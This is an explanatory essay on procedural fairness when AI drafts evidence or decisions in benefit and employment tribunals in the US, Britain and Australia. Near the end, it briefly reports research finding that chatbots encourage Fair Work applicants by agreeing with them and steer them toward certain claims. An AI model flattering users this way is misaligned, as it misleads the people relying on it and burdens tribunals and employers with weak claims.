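# Procedural safeguards when AI drafts or decides administrative cases

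## What is administrative adjudication, and where does AI enter it?

In administrative adjudication, a government agency or tribunal decides one person's case by applying legal rules to it. The case may concern a pension, a disability benefit, a care package or a visa. A tribunal is a body outside the ordinary courts that hears disputes, often with agencies, under simpler procedures and looser rules of evidence. US federal agencies alone decide millions of cases a year, and tens of thousands of officials take part, according to the *Statement of Principles for Administrative Adjudication* (2024) from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure.

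Agencies have used software in this work for decades. Some now also use generative AI (models that produce text, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini), and so do claimants. The effect on a claimant depends a good deal on the stage at which the software is used.

### One claim, from application to court

Denise Kowal, an invented claimant, packed orders in an American warehouse until she left to look after her sick mother. She has now applied for unemployment insurance, which state agencies run under federal oversight.

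*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens next. An adjudicator, the official who decides the case, has to determine whether Denise earned enough in the period that counts and whether she left through no fault of her own. Leaving to care for a sick relative can qualify. The agency also asks her former employer why she left, and the employer replies that she stopped turning up. The adjudicator then has to question one or both of them, which can take weeks. If nobody had disputed anything, the first payment would have arrived two to three weeks after she applied. The US Department of Labor considers a state's performance acceptable when 87% of first payments go out within 14 days, or within 21 days in states that have no unpaid waiting week.

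The adjudicator believes the employer. Denise gets a notice that tells her what the agency decided, why, and how to challenge it. In some states, such as Michigan, the agency first reviews its own decision. Elsewhere, her appeal goes straight to a hearing before an administrative law judge or referee, who had no part in the first decision and listens to both sides. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a state is prompt enough if it decides 60% of these appeals within 30 days and 80% within 45.

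If Denise loses again, she can usually go to a second-level appeals board. A 2020 copy of the Labor Department's *Core Measures* sets targets for the average age of pending cases of below 30 days at the first level and below 40 at the second. *Michigan unemployment system shows mixed results in 2025 report*, a local news story from Moody on the Market, says Michigan took 24 days to resolve first appeals and 36 days for the second level. The next stage is a state court, where the judge mostly considers whether the decision was lawful and does not rehear the evidence. The federal targets do not cover that stage. Even if everyone keeps to schedule and she wins at the first hearing, Denise may go two or three months without the money.

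Britain and Australia have much the same sequence under other names.

| Stage | US unemployment insurance | Universal Credit, Great Britain | Social security, Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First decision | State agency adjudicator | Decision-maker at the Department for Work and Pensions | Services Australia officer |
| Internal review | Only in some states | "Mandatory reconsideration" by the department | Authorised review officer |
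| Hearing | Administrative law judge or referee | First-tier Tribunal | Administrative Review Tribunal |
| Further appeal | Usually an appeals board, then state court | Upper Tribunal on a point of law, then the higher courts | Second review in the same tribunal, then the Federal Court on a point of law |

The Australian tribunal carries out merits review, in which it examines afresh whether the decision was right, rather than whether it was lawful.

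### Cases with a hearing and cases without

American lawyers used to divide federal adjudication into "formal" and "informal". These labels are misleading because some "informal" hearings look more like trials than the formal ones do. *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication* (Asimow 2023), a report for ACUS, instead uses three types, which ACUS has adopted in its own recommendations.

In Type A, a statute requires a hearing under the formal provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies act. An administrative law judge presides, and the vast majority of cases concern Social Security disability. Type B covers hearings that another source of law requires, such as a different statute, an agency's own regulation or the Constitution. Immigration courts and the Board of Veterans' Appeals hold Type B hearings. Both types involve an evidentiary hearing, in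 which the parties submit evidence and can rebut each other's, and the adjudicator must decide the facts on that record alone.

Type C is everything else, where no law requires such a hearing. An official may decide from documents, an interview or an inspection, and the same official often reconsiders the decision if it is disputed. Asimow's examples range from a forest ranger giving out the last campsite to the refusal of citizenship. He considers the number of Type C decisions enormous and impossible to count. If software puts an error into a Type C file, an independent person might never read that file unless the claimant goes to court.

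Types A, B and C apply only to federal agencies, so they do not cover Denise's state hearing, though it works much like a Type A or B case. Britain and Australia do not use these categories either. Their closest equivalent to Types A and B is a decision that the person can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal in Britain or the Administrative Review Tribunal in Australia. Without that right of appeal, a decision is closest to Type C, and the person can only seek an internal review or make a complaint, if either is available, or challenge the decision's legality in court.

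### Why welfare needed a prior hearing and disability benefits did not

Procedural fairness is the duty to tell people the case against them and give them a hearing before an unbiased decision-maker. In the United States it is called procedural due process, and two Supreme Court decisions from the 1970s still shape what benefit claimants can expect from it.

The first is the US Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which concerned how New York City stopped welfare payments. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was eligible first talked to her. If a supervisor shared the doubts, the city sent the recipient a letter with its reasons and gave her seven days to ask a higher official to review the file. She could include a written statement. If that official also found her ineligible, the payments stopped at once. She could get a proper hearing before an independent officer only afterwards.

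The Court had no quarrel with the city's letter. Its objection was that recipients could not speak to the official who decided, or question the witnesses against them. It held that before a cut-off a recipient must have:

- timely notice with detailed reasons
- a chance to present evidence and argument orally and to cross-examine adverse witnesses
- a lawyer, if she can find one
- an impartial decision-maker who took no part in the decision under review
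- a decision that rests on the law and the evidence at the hearing, with reasons

The argument depended on the risk of destitution. Stopping welfare during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and someone searching for food would struggle to fight a bureaucracy. Letters could not replace speaking, because most recipients could not write effectively or pay someone to write for them. The Court accepted that hearings would cost money and that the city would probably never recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying money it "does not owe, never has owed, and never could owe". He also complained that a balancing test offered no way to predict how the next case would be decided.

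Six years later it came out the other way. George Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire. The state agency collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, then wrote to say that it thought his disability had ended, and why. He disputed this by letter, and the payments stopped. The law gave him a full hearing later, but he wanted one first. Justice Powell, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), set out three factors for deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires:

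1. the private interest that the official action affects;
2. the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedures, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the extra procedure would take.

On the first factor, disability benefits do not depend on poverty. A person who loses them may have savings or a spouse's wage, and can apply for welfare if there is nothing else. Powell admitted that the difference "can be overstated", since the wait for a final decision was then more than a year. On the second, the cases depended mostly on medical reports. Doctors can write up their findings better than most welfare recipients can, and a claimant's representative could see the whole file and answer the agency's tentative conclusions. On the third, nearly everyone would ask for a hearing if payments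 continued until then, and the cost might come out of other claimants' benefits. The Court therefore required no hearing before the cut-off. Justice William Brennan, in dissent, called it speculative to assume the loss would be limited, and pointed out that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and had to sleep in one bed.

The parties also disputed error rates, and their figures show how much any such rate depends on which decisions are counted. Of the reconsideration decisions that people appealed, 58.6% were reversed, but measured against a wider base, the reversal rate was 3.3%. Both figures can be correct when most people never appeal. Powell gave neither much weight, partly because claimants could add new medical evidence along the way, so a reversal did not prove that the first official was wrong on the evidence available at the time.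 He was concerned with the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". An agency cannot know that risk without measuring it, so Ho and colleagues read *Mathews* as a reason to test whole systems.

*Goldberg* and *Mathews* both concerned people whose payments the government had stopped. Denise has not yet received any payments, and her right to a hearing comes from the Social Security Act, which requires states to offer one to anyone whose unemployment claim they deny. If the agency had paid her and then cut her off on suspicion of fraud, both cases would bear directly on hers.

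### The four places where AI enters

AI can first enter through the claimant's own submission. Denise can ask a chatbot to write her appeal and get a fluent letter, though it may cite legal authorities that do not exist. This weakens one premise of *Goldberg*, that poor claimants cannot put their case in writing, but a fluent letter may still leave out the fact that matters. AI may also have shaped her claim before she began writing. Ho and colleagues found chatbots on government websites in 25 states. Most gave preset answers, but when the researchers typed a sample claimant's earnings into Indiana's chatbot, it misstated the earnings rules and told them that the claimant met two of the requirements.

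AI also produces evidence for the agency. Software compares Denise's dates with payroll records, or scores her claim for signs of fraud, and the result goes into her file. California stopped payment on 1.1 million claims that a contractor's fraud-detection system had flagged. About 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate.

AI can then help draft the decision. Nevada has worked with Google on a tool that analyses the transcript and documents from an unemployment appeal and recommends an outcome. The state says that this cuts the work from several hours to five minutes and that a human referee reviews every case.

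Finally, software can make the decision itself. During the pandemic, Wisconsin used a model, also built with Google, on claims that were stuck because staff could not immediately verify eligibility. If the model's confidence was high enough, it released the claim for payment. Staff handled the rest, and officials stressed that the model did not deny any claims.

The lines between these uses are not firm. For example, a recommendation that officials nearly always accept is hard to tell apart from a decision. The Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Senate committee report, covers systems that make a decision, make an interim assessment, recommend a result, guide an official through the facts and law, or automate part of the fact-finding.

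### Fixed rules, learned patterns and generated text

"AI" in this field covers systems that go wrong in different ways. Fixed-rule software follows steps that people wrote, such as a formula for calculating a payment. The same facts always give the same answer, and anyone with access to the rules can check them for mistakes. Machine learning derives its own patterns from past cases. Wisconsin's model learned from four million claims that humans had decided, so it could pick up their errors along with their knowledge, and there is no written rule to quote to a claimant. Generative AI can also return different content for the same input, as Professor Jie Lu told Australian senators.

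Most of the well-documented failures involved fixed rules. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's annual income evenly across fortnights and used the resulting figures to charge them with debts. Michigan's MiDAS system, which accused tens of thousands of people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015, also applied rules written by its designers, although Ho and colleagues discuss it under AI fraud detection. These cases are good evidence of what happens when one repeatable error reaches thousands of people at once, but weaker evidence about generative systems, which might make a different mistake in each file and so leave no pattern to notice.

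### How well do people do it?

A machine's error rate means little unless it is compared with the human error rate. In 2020, roughly one American adult in eight received unemployment benefits, and nearly 40 million people received food assistance. Staff also have a hard job. California's unemployment agency works with some 3,600 eligibility requirements, and one employee there still called himself the new guy after 17 years.

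Each quarter, the federal government audits a sample of 60 to 100 of each state's unemployment decisions and scores each out of 100, taking off points for thin fact-finding, misapplied law or poor written reasons. A decision needs at least 95 to pass, and a state meets the standard if 75% of its decisions pass. From 2010 to 2019, mostly quiet years, states met the standard 52% of the time. New Jersey, Florida and Pennsylvania met it less than 5% of the time. *Workers Denied* (2025), by the workers' advocacy group NELP, explains that the Labor Department separately samples denied claims to check whether the denial was right.

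Food assistance looks worse. The Department of Agriculture counted 34% of denials as improper in 2019 and 45% in 2023. Those figures include denials with a procedural fault, such as inadequate notice, so the share of denials that turned away eligible people is lower by an unknown amount.

Delay is another problem. Early in the pandemic, new unemployment claims ran at 11 to 33 times their previous level. Minnesota's agency needed about 4,000 staff but had about 1,500. Across the country, around 250,000 applicants waited more than 70 days for their first payment. Recovery was slow. The US Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025) reports that 61.2% of first payments were on time in fiscal 2022 and 69.1% in 2023, below the 87% standard. By 2025, Michigan was back to making 89% of first payments within 21 days, but its improper payment rate was 21%. Miller's *Improper payments rose to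 $183B in 2025* (2026) reports a national rate of 14.9% in fiscal 2025, or about $5.6 billion. Improper payments include underpayments as well as overpayments.

Wisconsin is the only case here with figures for both machine and human decisions. According to the state, the model cleared a backlog of 770,000 claims in a month. Its projected weekly error rate ranged from 5.5% to 26.8% over its six months of use, while 29% to 33% of decisions failed the ordinary federal audit. But a correct decision also fails that audit if its explanation is weak, and the state's auditors found that the agency had tested the model's accuracy only before launch. These figures therefore don't show whether the model or the staff made more mistakes.

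## What do tribunals check when the rules of evidence do not apply?

The referee who hears Denise's appeal has only one file, whereas Wisconsin's auditors could examine many decisions. The law allows almost anything into that file.

A court first decides whether a piece of evidence is admissible, meaning whether the judge or jury may consider it at all, and then how much weight to give it. Most tribunals go almost straight to weight. This matters for software because the checks that would test its reliability are mostly part of deciding admissibility.

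### The rules in three countries

Section 556(d) of the US Administrative Procedure Act governs the hearings that Asimow calls Type A. As printed in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, it lets an agency receive any oral or documentary evidence and requires it to exclude only what is irrelevant, immaterial or unduly repetitious. The agency still needs "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence" to support its order. Each party may present its case, rebut the other side's evidence, and cross-examine as far as "a full and true disclosure of the facts" requires. But when an agency decides claims for money or benefits, it may take all or part of the evidence in writing if this does not prejudice a party.

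In Britain, the First-tier Tribunal hears benefit appeals under the Social Entitlement Chamber Rules of 2008. Rule 15 allows it to admit evidence that a civil court would not admit or that the original decision-maker did not have. The tribunal can also exclude evidence that arrived late or would be unfair to admit.

Section 591 of Australia's Fair Work Act exempts the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal, from the rules of evidence and procedure, whether or not it holds a hearing. Section 52 of the Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024 gives a similar exemption to the tribunal that reviews social security decisions, and lets it inform itself in any way it considers appropriate. That tribunal must still give each party a reasonable opportunity to present a case.

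None of these provisions requires adjudicators to believe the evidence they admit. Under a US environmental hearing rule in the *Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)*, the weight of evidence depends on its reliability and probative value, meaning how much it tends to prove. Some agencies also place mild limits on what they admit. An agriculture rule reproduced on CustomsMobile excludes, as far as practicable, evidence of a kind that responsible people do not usually rely on.

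### What a court would have tested

| Check | Question in a US federal court | Usual position in a tribunal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authenticity | Is there enough evidence to find that the item is what the party says it is? | The adjudicator accepts the agency's file as genuine unless someone disputes it |
| Hearsay | Does a party rely on an out-of-court statement to prove that its contents are true, and does an exception cover it? | The statement comes in, though it may count for less |
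| Expert method | Does the opinion rest on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied? | Weaknesses in the method reduce the weight, if anyone notices them |
| Cross-examination | Can the other side question the witness? | Often only if the claimant asks for the witness to attend |

The third check comes from Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires the party offering expert testimony to show that the testimony is more likely than not reliable. The authenticity check is much weaker, because a genuine printout can still contain a wrong answer.

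### Pedro Perales and the absent doctors

The leading American case on written evidence in benefit hearings is the Supreme Court's *Richardson v. Perales* (1971). Pedro Perales, a truck driver from San Antonio, said he had injured his back lifting an object at work. His own doctor, Max Morales, saw him more than 30 times and considered him totally and permanently disabled. The agency sent him to an orthopaedic surgeon, who reported that he was "obviously holding back and limiting all of his motions, intentionally". Other doctors also reported against him.

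None of those doctors came to the hearing, though Perales, Morales and a former colleague did. Perales's lawyer objected that the reports were hearsay, that he could not cross-examine their writers, and that nobody had proved the writers were licensed to practise in Texas. The hearing examiner overruled him and admitted the reports. The examiner also heard a medical adviser, paid by the government, who had read the evidence but never examined Perales. The lawyer cross-examined this adviser, but Perales lost the case.

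A federal appeals court agreed that the reports were admissible, but held that they could not support the denial when Perales had objected to them and live witnesses contradicted them. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. The Social Security Act allows evidence "even though inadmissible under rules of evidence applicable to court procedure", and the majority approved, reasoning that a hearing should make sense to an ordinary claimant and not be "stiff and comfortable only for the trained attorney". The Court also quoted with approval the government's statement that a system making millions of determinations "must be fair—and it must work".

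The holding has conditions that matter for software. The Social Security Administration's *SSR 71-53c* (1971), an official ruling that adopts the case, describes a report by a licensed physician who has examined the claimant and sets out findings within his area of competence. Perales could also have asked for subpoenas to make the doctors attend, but his lawyer never did.

Later courts applied the conditions. Mass Legal Services' *Browne V. Richardson* summarises a case in which a doctor had only reviewed the written medical evidence, and had neither examined the claimant nor testified. The doctor's report could not support a denial on its own because it was "hearsay based on hearsay". Hall Approved's *Josephine Gullo v. Joseph Califano, Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare* reproduces a ruling that a judge breached due process by relying substantially on a doctor's report that the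 claimant had no opportunity to rebut.

### Substantial evidence on appeal

Showing that the examiner weighed the reports badly might not have helped Perales. A federal court that reviews a Social Security denial must accept the agency's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" supports them. This standard is less demanding than it sounds. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the Supreme Court repeated the usual definition, which requires more than a "mere scintilla" of evidence, and evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion". Two adjudicators could therefore reach opposite results on the same file, and a court could uphold both.

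*Biestek* is also the closest the Supreme Court has come to addressing the problem of secret methods. An expert relied on private market surveys to testify about how many jobs were available to Michael Biestek, a disabled man. The expert refused his lawyer's request to see the surveys, and the administrative law judge denied benefits based on her testimony. The Court declined to hold that such a refusal always disqualifies the expert's evidence. According to Justia's *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), a summary of the opinion, a refusal can still undercut an expert's credibility when her testimony has other shortcomings, and can interfere with effective cross-examination.

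An agency could use *Biestek* to argue that a software vendor's trade secrets do not bar the use of its software's output as evidence. But Biestek's lawyer could question the expert about her experience and how she had reached her numbers, and she had to answer in front of the judge. The comparison is weaker if an agency submits only a printout, because there may be nobody to question.

### A fraud score in two forums

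In a variation on Denise's story, the agency pays her for ten weeks. Its software then gives her claim a fraud score of 87 out of 100, partly because her former employer says she stopped turning up. The agency wants its money back, and Denise has no lawyer.

Suppose an agency had to prove this in a federal court, which it normally would not. It calls an investigator who can print the score but doesn't know how the software calculates it. A certificate can establish that the printout came from the agency's system. If the agency relies on the employer's letter to prove that Denise walked out, the letter is hearsay, and the employer will have to testify unless an exception applies.

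The score is harder to classify. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains why existing rules fit it badly. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee, which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts. The hearsay rule probably does not apply to machine output, since the cure for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program. Rule 702 would apply if an expert used the score to reach an opinion, but it is unclear whether it applies when the witness merely "pressed the button". So the score might be admitted with little more than the certificate to support it. And if Denise doesn't know that she can object, the judge may never consider the point.

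The tribunal's referee receives both the printout and the letter in the agency's file. The referee can phone the employer and ask who last saw Denise at work. Denise can show a text message telling her manager that her mother was ill, without having to authenticate it formally. This may well work better than a trial for establishing why she left.

The score gets no such treatment. The referee might read 87 as an 87% chance of fraud, but a score need not be a probability, and that reading could be badly mistaken. California's system was wrong about more than half of the claims it flagged, so a flag with nothing else in the file could not have satisfied an adjudicator who had to find fraud more likely than not. The referee in Denise's case cannot judge her score this way unless somebody supplies the same figure for the software that produced it.

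Decisions about weight are also recorded less fully than decisions about admissibility. A judge who excludes a document makes a ruling that the losing party can appeal, but a referee can rely heavily on a score and write only that they considered all the evidence.

### If the machine wrote a medical summary

An agency might use a language model to condense a disability claimant's 400 pages of medical records into a three-page summary, then put the summary at the front of the file. The summary might describe the claimant's back pain as having "resolved" in March.

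In court, the agency would need a proper basis for the records themselves and probably a doctor to interpret them. The doctor might use the summary to prepare, but would have to defend the opinion under questioning. A tribunal can admit the summary without these steps. But the summary does not fit the description in *Perales*, because the model has no licence, has examined nobody, and has no area of competence in the sense the Court meant. The model is closer to the doctor in *Browne* who only read the file, although that doctor had medical training. Courts have since given some reports by non-examining doctors more weight than *Browne* did, so the case is an analogy and does not settle how they would treat a machine.

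A summary is easier to check than a score because its source is in the same file. An adjudicator who checks the March records may find that the doctor described the pain as "not resolved". The summary should then get almost no weight, because it adds no fact that is not already in the records. The adjudicator can use it to find a page but should not base a finding on it. The agency presumably bought the software so that people would not have to read the records, but this safeguard works only if someone does.

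### What an adjudicator needs to know

The rules tell adjudicators to weigh evidence without telling them how to weigh software. The draft note in Furman's report has a usable list of considerations, although its drafters wrote it for judges and for a rule that is not in force. Applied to Denise's fraud score, it gives roughly these questions:

- Did the developer build the tool for this purpose, or has the agency borrowed it from another one?
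- Do the training data represent people like Denise, including people who leave work to care for relatives?
- Has anyone validated it on similar cases, and how often was it wrong?
- What records does the system keep, and can the agency reproduce the score?
- Has anyone independent of the developer tested it?
- Has Denise received the kind of information that a human expert would have had to disclose?

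A referee should also ask whether the dates and wages used in the score are correct. Denise is the best person to answer that. She cannot answer the other questions, and the agency may not be able to either if a contractor runs the system.

According to the note, when nobody can explain how a system works, a court should usually find that the party offering its output has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this with an expert who explains how the system learned, and with validation studies that show a low error rate. This also seems a reasonable rule of thumb for how much weight a tribunal should give the output. A referee does not need to understand every calculation in a fraud model if there is good evidence about how often it wrongly flags people. Without an explanation or an error rate, the score gives the referee a reason to investigate but very little reason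 to find fraud.

American hearing officers already have some power to ask questions themselves. The Social Security regulations that the Court quoted in *Perales* required the examiner to "inquire fully into the matters at issue". This makes the adjudicator responsible for part of the inquiry, which helps a claimant who does not know what a validation study is. But inquiry takes time, and a state with federal targets for prompt appeals will not want a long correspondence with a software company.

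### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require a party that offers machine output without a witness, or through a lay witness, to meet the reliability standards of Rule 702. The rule would apply only if the same conclusion from a human would count as expert testimony. The drafting committee published the first version of the rule for public comment in August 2025.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings, according to its *Meeting Agenda* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already using AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Others saw no problem yet. Most commentators thought that the term "machine-generated" was too broad. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026)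 reports that the American Bar Association called the rule redundant. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), an advocacy group, feared that the rule would encourage parties to introduce unreliable evidence.

The committee's rewritten draft would cover "artificial intelligence" and ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party would also have to give reasonable notice that it intended to use the evidence. But on 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send this version out for comment, and in June its parent committee left the rule for revision and further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

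The committee then planned an October 2026 symposium. According to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, one question was whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (undated) describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026) estimated that even if they revive it, the rule could not take effect for more than three years.

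Even then, Rule 707 would not bind most agencies, because the Federal Rules of Evidence govern the federal courts. Section 556(d) and the Social Security Act would still let agencies receive the output as evidence, and Denise's hearing takes place under state law. The rule also would not usually apply when a court later reviews the decision, since the court works from the existing record.

There are minor exceptions. A hearing regulation of the ATF, the US firearms and alcohol agency, refers to the evidence rules for civil cases tried without a jury, but lets the administrative law judge relax them. A new court rule might therefore affect ATF hearings. Its effect on other agencies would probably be indirect, if adjudicators asked the questions it sets for courts, or if vendors produced validation studies for court use and claimants could then ask to see them.

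### Would stricter rules help claimants?

A drawback of adopting something like Rule 707 in tribunals is that strict rules also restrict the claimant's evidence. Denise may want to rely on a letter from her mother's doctor, a screenshot and her neighbour's account of what the manager said. Under strict rules, a lawyer for the employer could object to all three. Perales himself benefited from the loose rules, since the examiner accepted written reports from Morales and from the surgeon who had operated on him. A general reliability test for AI would also apply to the filings that claimants now write with chatbots.

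However, the justification for informality assumed evidence like that in *Perales*, where separate doctors had each examined the claimant and he could have required them to attend and answer questions. An agency's software can put the same untested claim into thousands of files, and each claimant has to respond to it alone. The claimants whom informality is meant to help are also the least likely to ask for the software's error rate.

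A narrower rule could add a requirement only for agencies. The tribunal would still receive all the evidence, but an agency that relied on a score would have to submit basic facts about its accuracy, or the adjudicator would give the score little weight. A claimant with a doctor's letter would not have to submit anything more. Agencies would object that a fraud model loses its value if its workings become public. That would be a reasonable objection to disclosing the exact triggers, but an agency can disclose an error rate without revealing them.

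### Does access to evidence decide who wins?

In *Beyond Explanation* (2026), Matthew Stewart, an independent researcher, argues that claimants need more than an explanation. A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73, he says, still cannot check the score, compare herself with others or test what would have changed it. He says a challenge can fail in five ways: the person gets no reasons, gets reasons but no evidence, has evidence but nowhere to take it, reaches a forum that has no clear standards, or wins but gets no remedy. His study focuses on people who have reasons but no evidence.

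He collected 168 cases from 2012 to 2025 in which someone challenged a decision where an algorithm had played a material role. The cases came from legal databases, regulators' enforcement actions, journalism, academic surveys and advocacy groups' lists. For each case he recorded whether the challengers had full, partial or no access to evidence about the system. Full access meant they had the inputs, the outputs, and either the logic or comparable cases. He also coded the quality of the explanation, the challengers' legal resources and the outcome. Success meant a judgment, an injunction, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000.

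| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing | Success rate among resolved cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

All six cases that failed despite full access concerned online platforms, which American law shields from liability for much of what users post. The quality of the explanation made almost no difference. Among people with access, 94% succeeded whether they received a detailed explanation or none. All four cases with a detailed explanation but no access failed.

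Thirty of the cases concern government benefits, and the list at the end of the paper shows seven of them as ongoing. All 20 that were resolved with access succeeded, compared with one of the three resolved without it. That one concerned California's fraud system, where the state reversed mass lockouts after a public outcry and pressure from legislators.

These numbers are striking, but we can infer little from them about an ordinary appeal. Stewart says the association almost certainly reflects selection: lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, strong cases may be more likely to win disclosure, and people who get access and find nothing wrong may give up. He also says his search may have missed some kinds of case, including administrative appeals, the kind that matters for Denise.

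The benefits group is also an odd mix. It includes the royal commission on Robodebt, the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020, two judgments about the Post Office's faulty accounting software, and an audit of how New York enforces a law on hiring tools. Most of these are inquiries, political reversals or large lawsuits. In the French case, the success was a court order to disclose the algorithm, so getting access and winning were largely the same thing.

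The coding is also a problem. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. Vague complaints are more likely to fail anyway, so this rule itself creates some of the link between access and success. Stewart also coded everything himself. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, his judgments on access matched 94% of the time, which shows he was consistent but not that another person would agree.

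The totals do not match either. One table has 11 resolved cases without access, another has 13, and the case list has 14. The text describes three of those 14, about Redfin, Macy's and LinkedIn, as cases where people had access and lost. Moving them would not reverse the pattern, but a gap this wide needs a more careful count.

A simpler objection is that people often win merits appeals without learning how the first decision was made, because they bring better evidence about themselves. The reversal figures in *Mathews* partly reflected new medical reports. If Denise can prove with a text message why she left, she does not need to know how the software assessed her. But if the score itself is the accusation, she does need to know, because she has no other fact to rebut. Stewart's argument is persuasive for that kind of case, and it rests more on fairness than on his percentages.

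His remedy is a right to test the system. After an adverse decision, the person would have 30 days to ask for access. She could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her case and see how the result changed. The agency would have to use the version of the software that made the decision. If it had not kept that version, a presumption would apply in her favour. Suppose Denise corrected one wrong employment date and her score fell from 87 to 20. The referee would have a concrete reason to distrust the original score, without anyone disclosing the model's code.

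She might not get to run that test herself. Stewart would let only licensed representatives test fraud systems, so that real fraudsters could not learn to evade them. He sorts decisions into three tiers by how much access people should have, but does not list government benefits in any of them. He also accepts that most people may need professional help to use the right, and suggests publicly funded testing services to provide it.

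## How are tribunals handling claims and evidence written with AI?

Claimants now also submit AI-written material to tribunals. The fullest figures on this come from Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears disputes between workers and employers. Its cases concern jobs rather than benefits, but many of the workers have no lawyer and, like a benefits tribunal, the Commission can accept almost anything as evidence.

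### The rise in claims

The yearly totals up to June 2025 come from Dynamic Business' *AI-written Fair Work claims are surging. Small businesses are paying the price*. The last row of the table uses a count from the Fair Work Commission's *Changes to processes, systems and information* (2026).

| Year to June | Lodgements (new cases) | Change from the year before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Until about 2023 | A little above 30,000 a year | |
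| 2023–24 | 40,190 | Up roughly 30% |
| 2024–25 | 44,075 | Up 10% |
| 2025–26 | 44,039 in the first ten months | Up about 20% if the pace continued |

Justice Adam Hatcher, president of the Fair Work Commission, said in August 2026 that its workload had grown by more than 70% in three years, according to QLS Proctor's *FWC issues Guidance Note on AI use* (2026).

The growth differs by type of claim. To claim unfair dismissal, a worker must have worked for the employer for a minimum period and must argue that the sacking was harsh, unjust or unreasonable. In a general protections claim, the worker argues that the employer punished them for a prohibited reason, such as making a complaint. HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent* explains that general protections claims are attractive because they require no minimum period of service, the employer has to disprove the prohibited reason, and damages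 are potentially uncapped. In the three months to September 2025, unfair dismissal claims were 43% above a three-year average and general protections claims about dismissal were 57% above it, according to emails in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *FOI documents for release*. Other general protections claims were up 135%, though there were only 694 of them.

The Fair Work Commission aims to process 90% of new cases within three working days, but early in 2026 it managed 57%. It also missed its target for issuing decisions within 12 weeks, for the first time in many years. QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026) reports that the Commission meanwhile had to cut about 11% from its budget.

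### Is AI the main cause?

Hatcher thinks AI has affected the number of dismissal claims. In a speech to Victorian barristers in February 2026, he called this "the only reasonable inference". A month later, in *Exposure draft of the Commission’s Guidance Note*, Hatcher (2026) argued that dismissal claims used to rise and fall with the labour market, and that this link broke down at about the time popular AI tools arrived. The Commission also kept finding AI-generated language in applications.

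By the Commission's rough calculation, the share of dismissed workers who contested their dismissal there rose from 75.6% in the year to February 2024 to 84.4% in the following year. Both years came after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the comparison has no baseline from before then.

The Fair Work Commission hired a firm, Pivot Management Consulting, to study how parties use AI. Human Resources Director's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* summarises the research, which included 18 interviews and surveys of 408 applicants and 211 respondents (the other side in a case, usually the employer). About 40% of the applicants had used generative AI to prepare or manage their case. Most of those used ChatGPT, and around 60% relied on free versions. The Commission's Members, who decide its cases, reported signs of AI in 50% to 75% of the cases they had handled over six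 months. That range covers use by either side and may include some human writing that Members mistook for AI output.

The research also describes how AI could produce extra claims. According to Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims*, chatbots steer people who cannot claim unfair dismissal towards general protections, remove much of the effort that used to put people off, and encourage applicants by agreeing with them. General protections claims have risen fastest, which fits this account. But the survey covered only people who had applied, so it does not show how many would have stayed away without AI.

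If 2025–26 continued as it began, the Commission received about 53,000 cases, some 22,000 more than it used to. The extra cases are a little over 40% of the total. On the survey's figures, AI could have caused all of this growth only if nearly every applicant who used it would not have applied otherwise. That is hard to believe, because many people who already planned to make a claim must have used ChatGPT to help write it. For AI to have caused just over half of the growth, about half of the AI users would have to be people who would not otherwise have applied. That is possible, particularly if some people hid their use from the researchers. The comparison is rough, because the Commission's total includes kinds of case that the survey did not cover.

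The timing only partly fits. The biggest jump, of nearly 10,000 cases, came in 2023–24, when chatbots were less capable and less widely used. Growth slowed to 10% the next year as AI use spread, then picked up again in 2025–26.

Claims can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. In its emails, the Commission mentions earlier spikes in dismissal claims from workers who lost their jobs over Covid vaccination. Individual disputes have been replacing collective ones for a decade. More applicants now represent themselves, though AI may be partly why.

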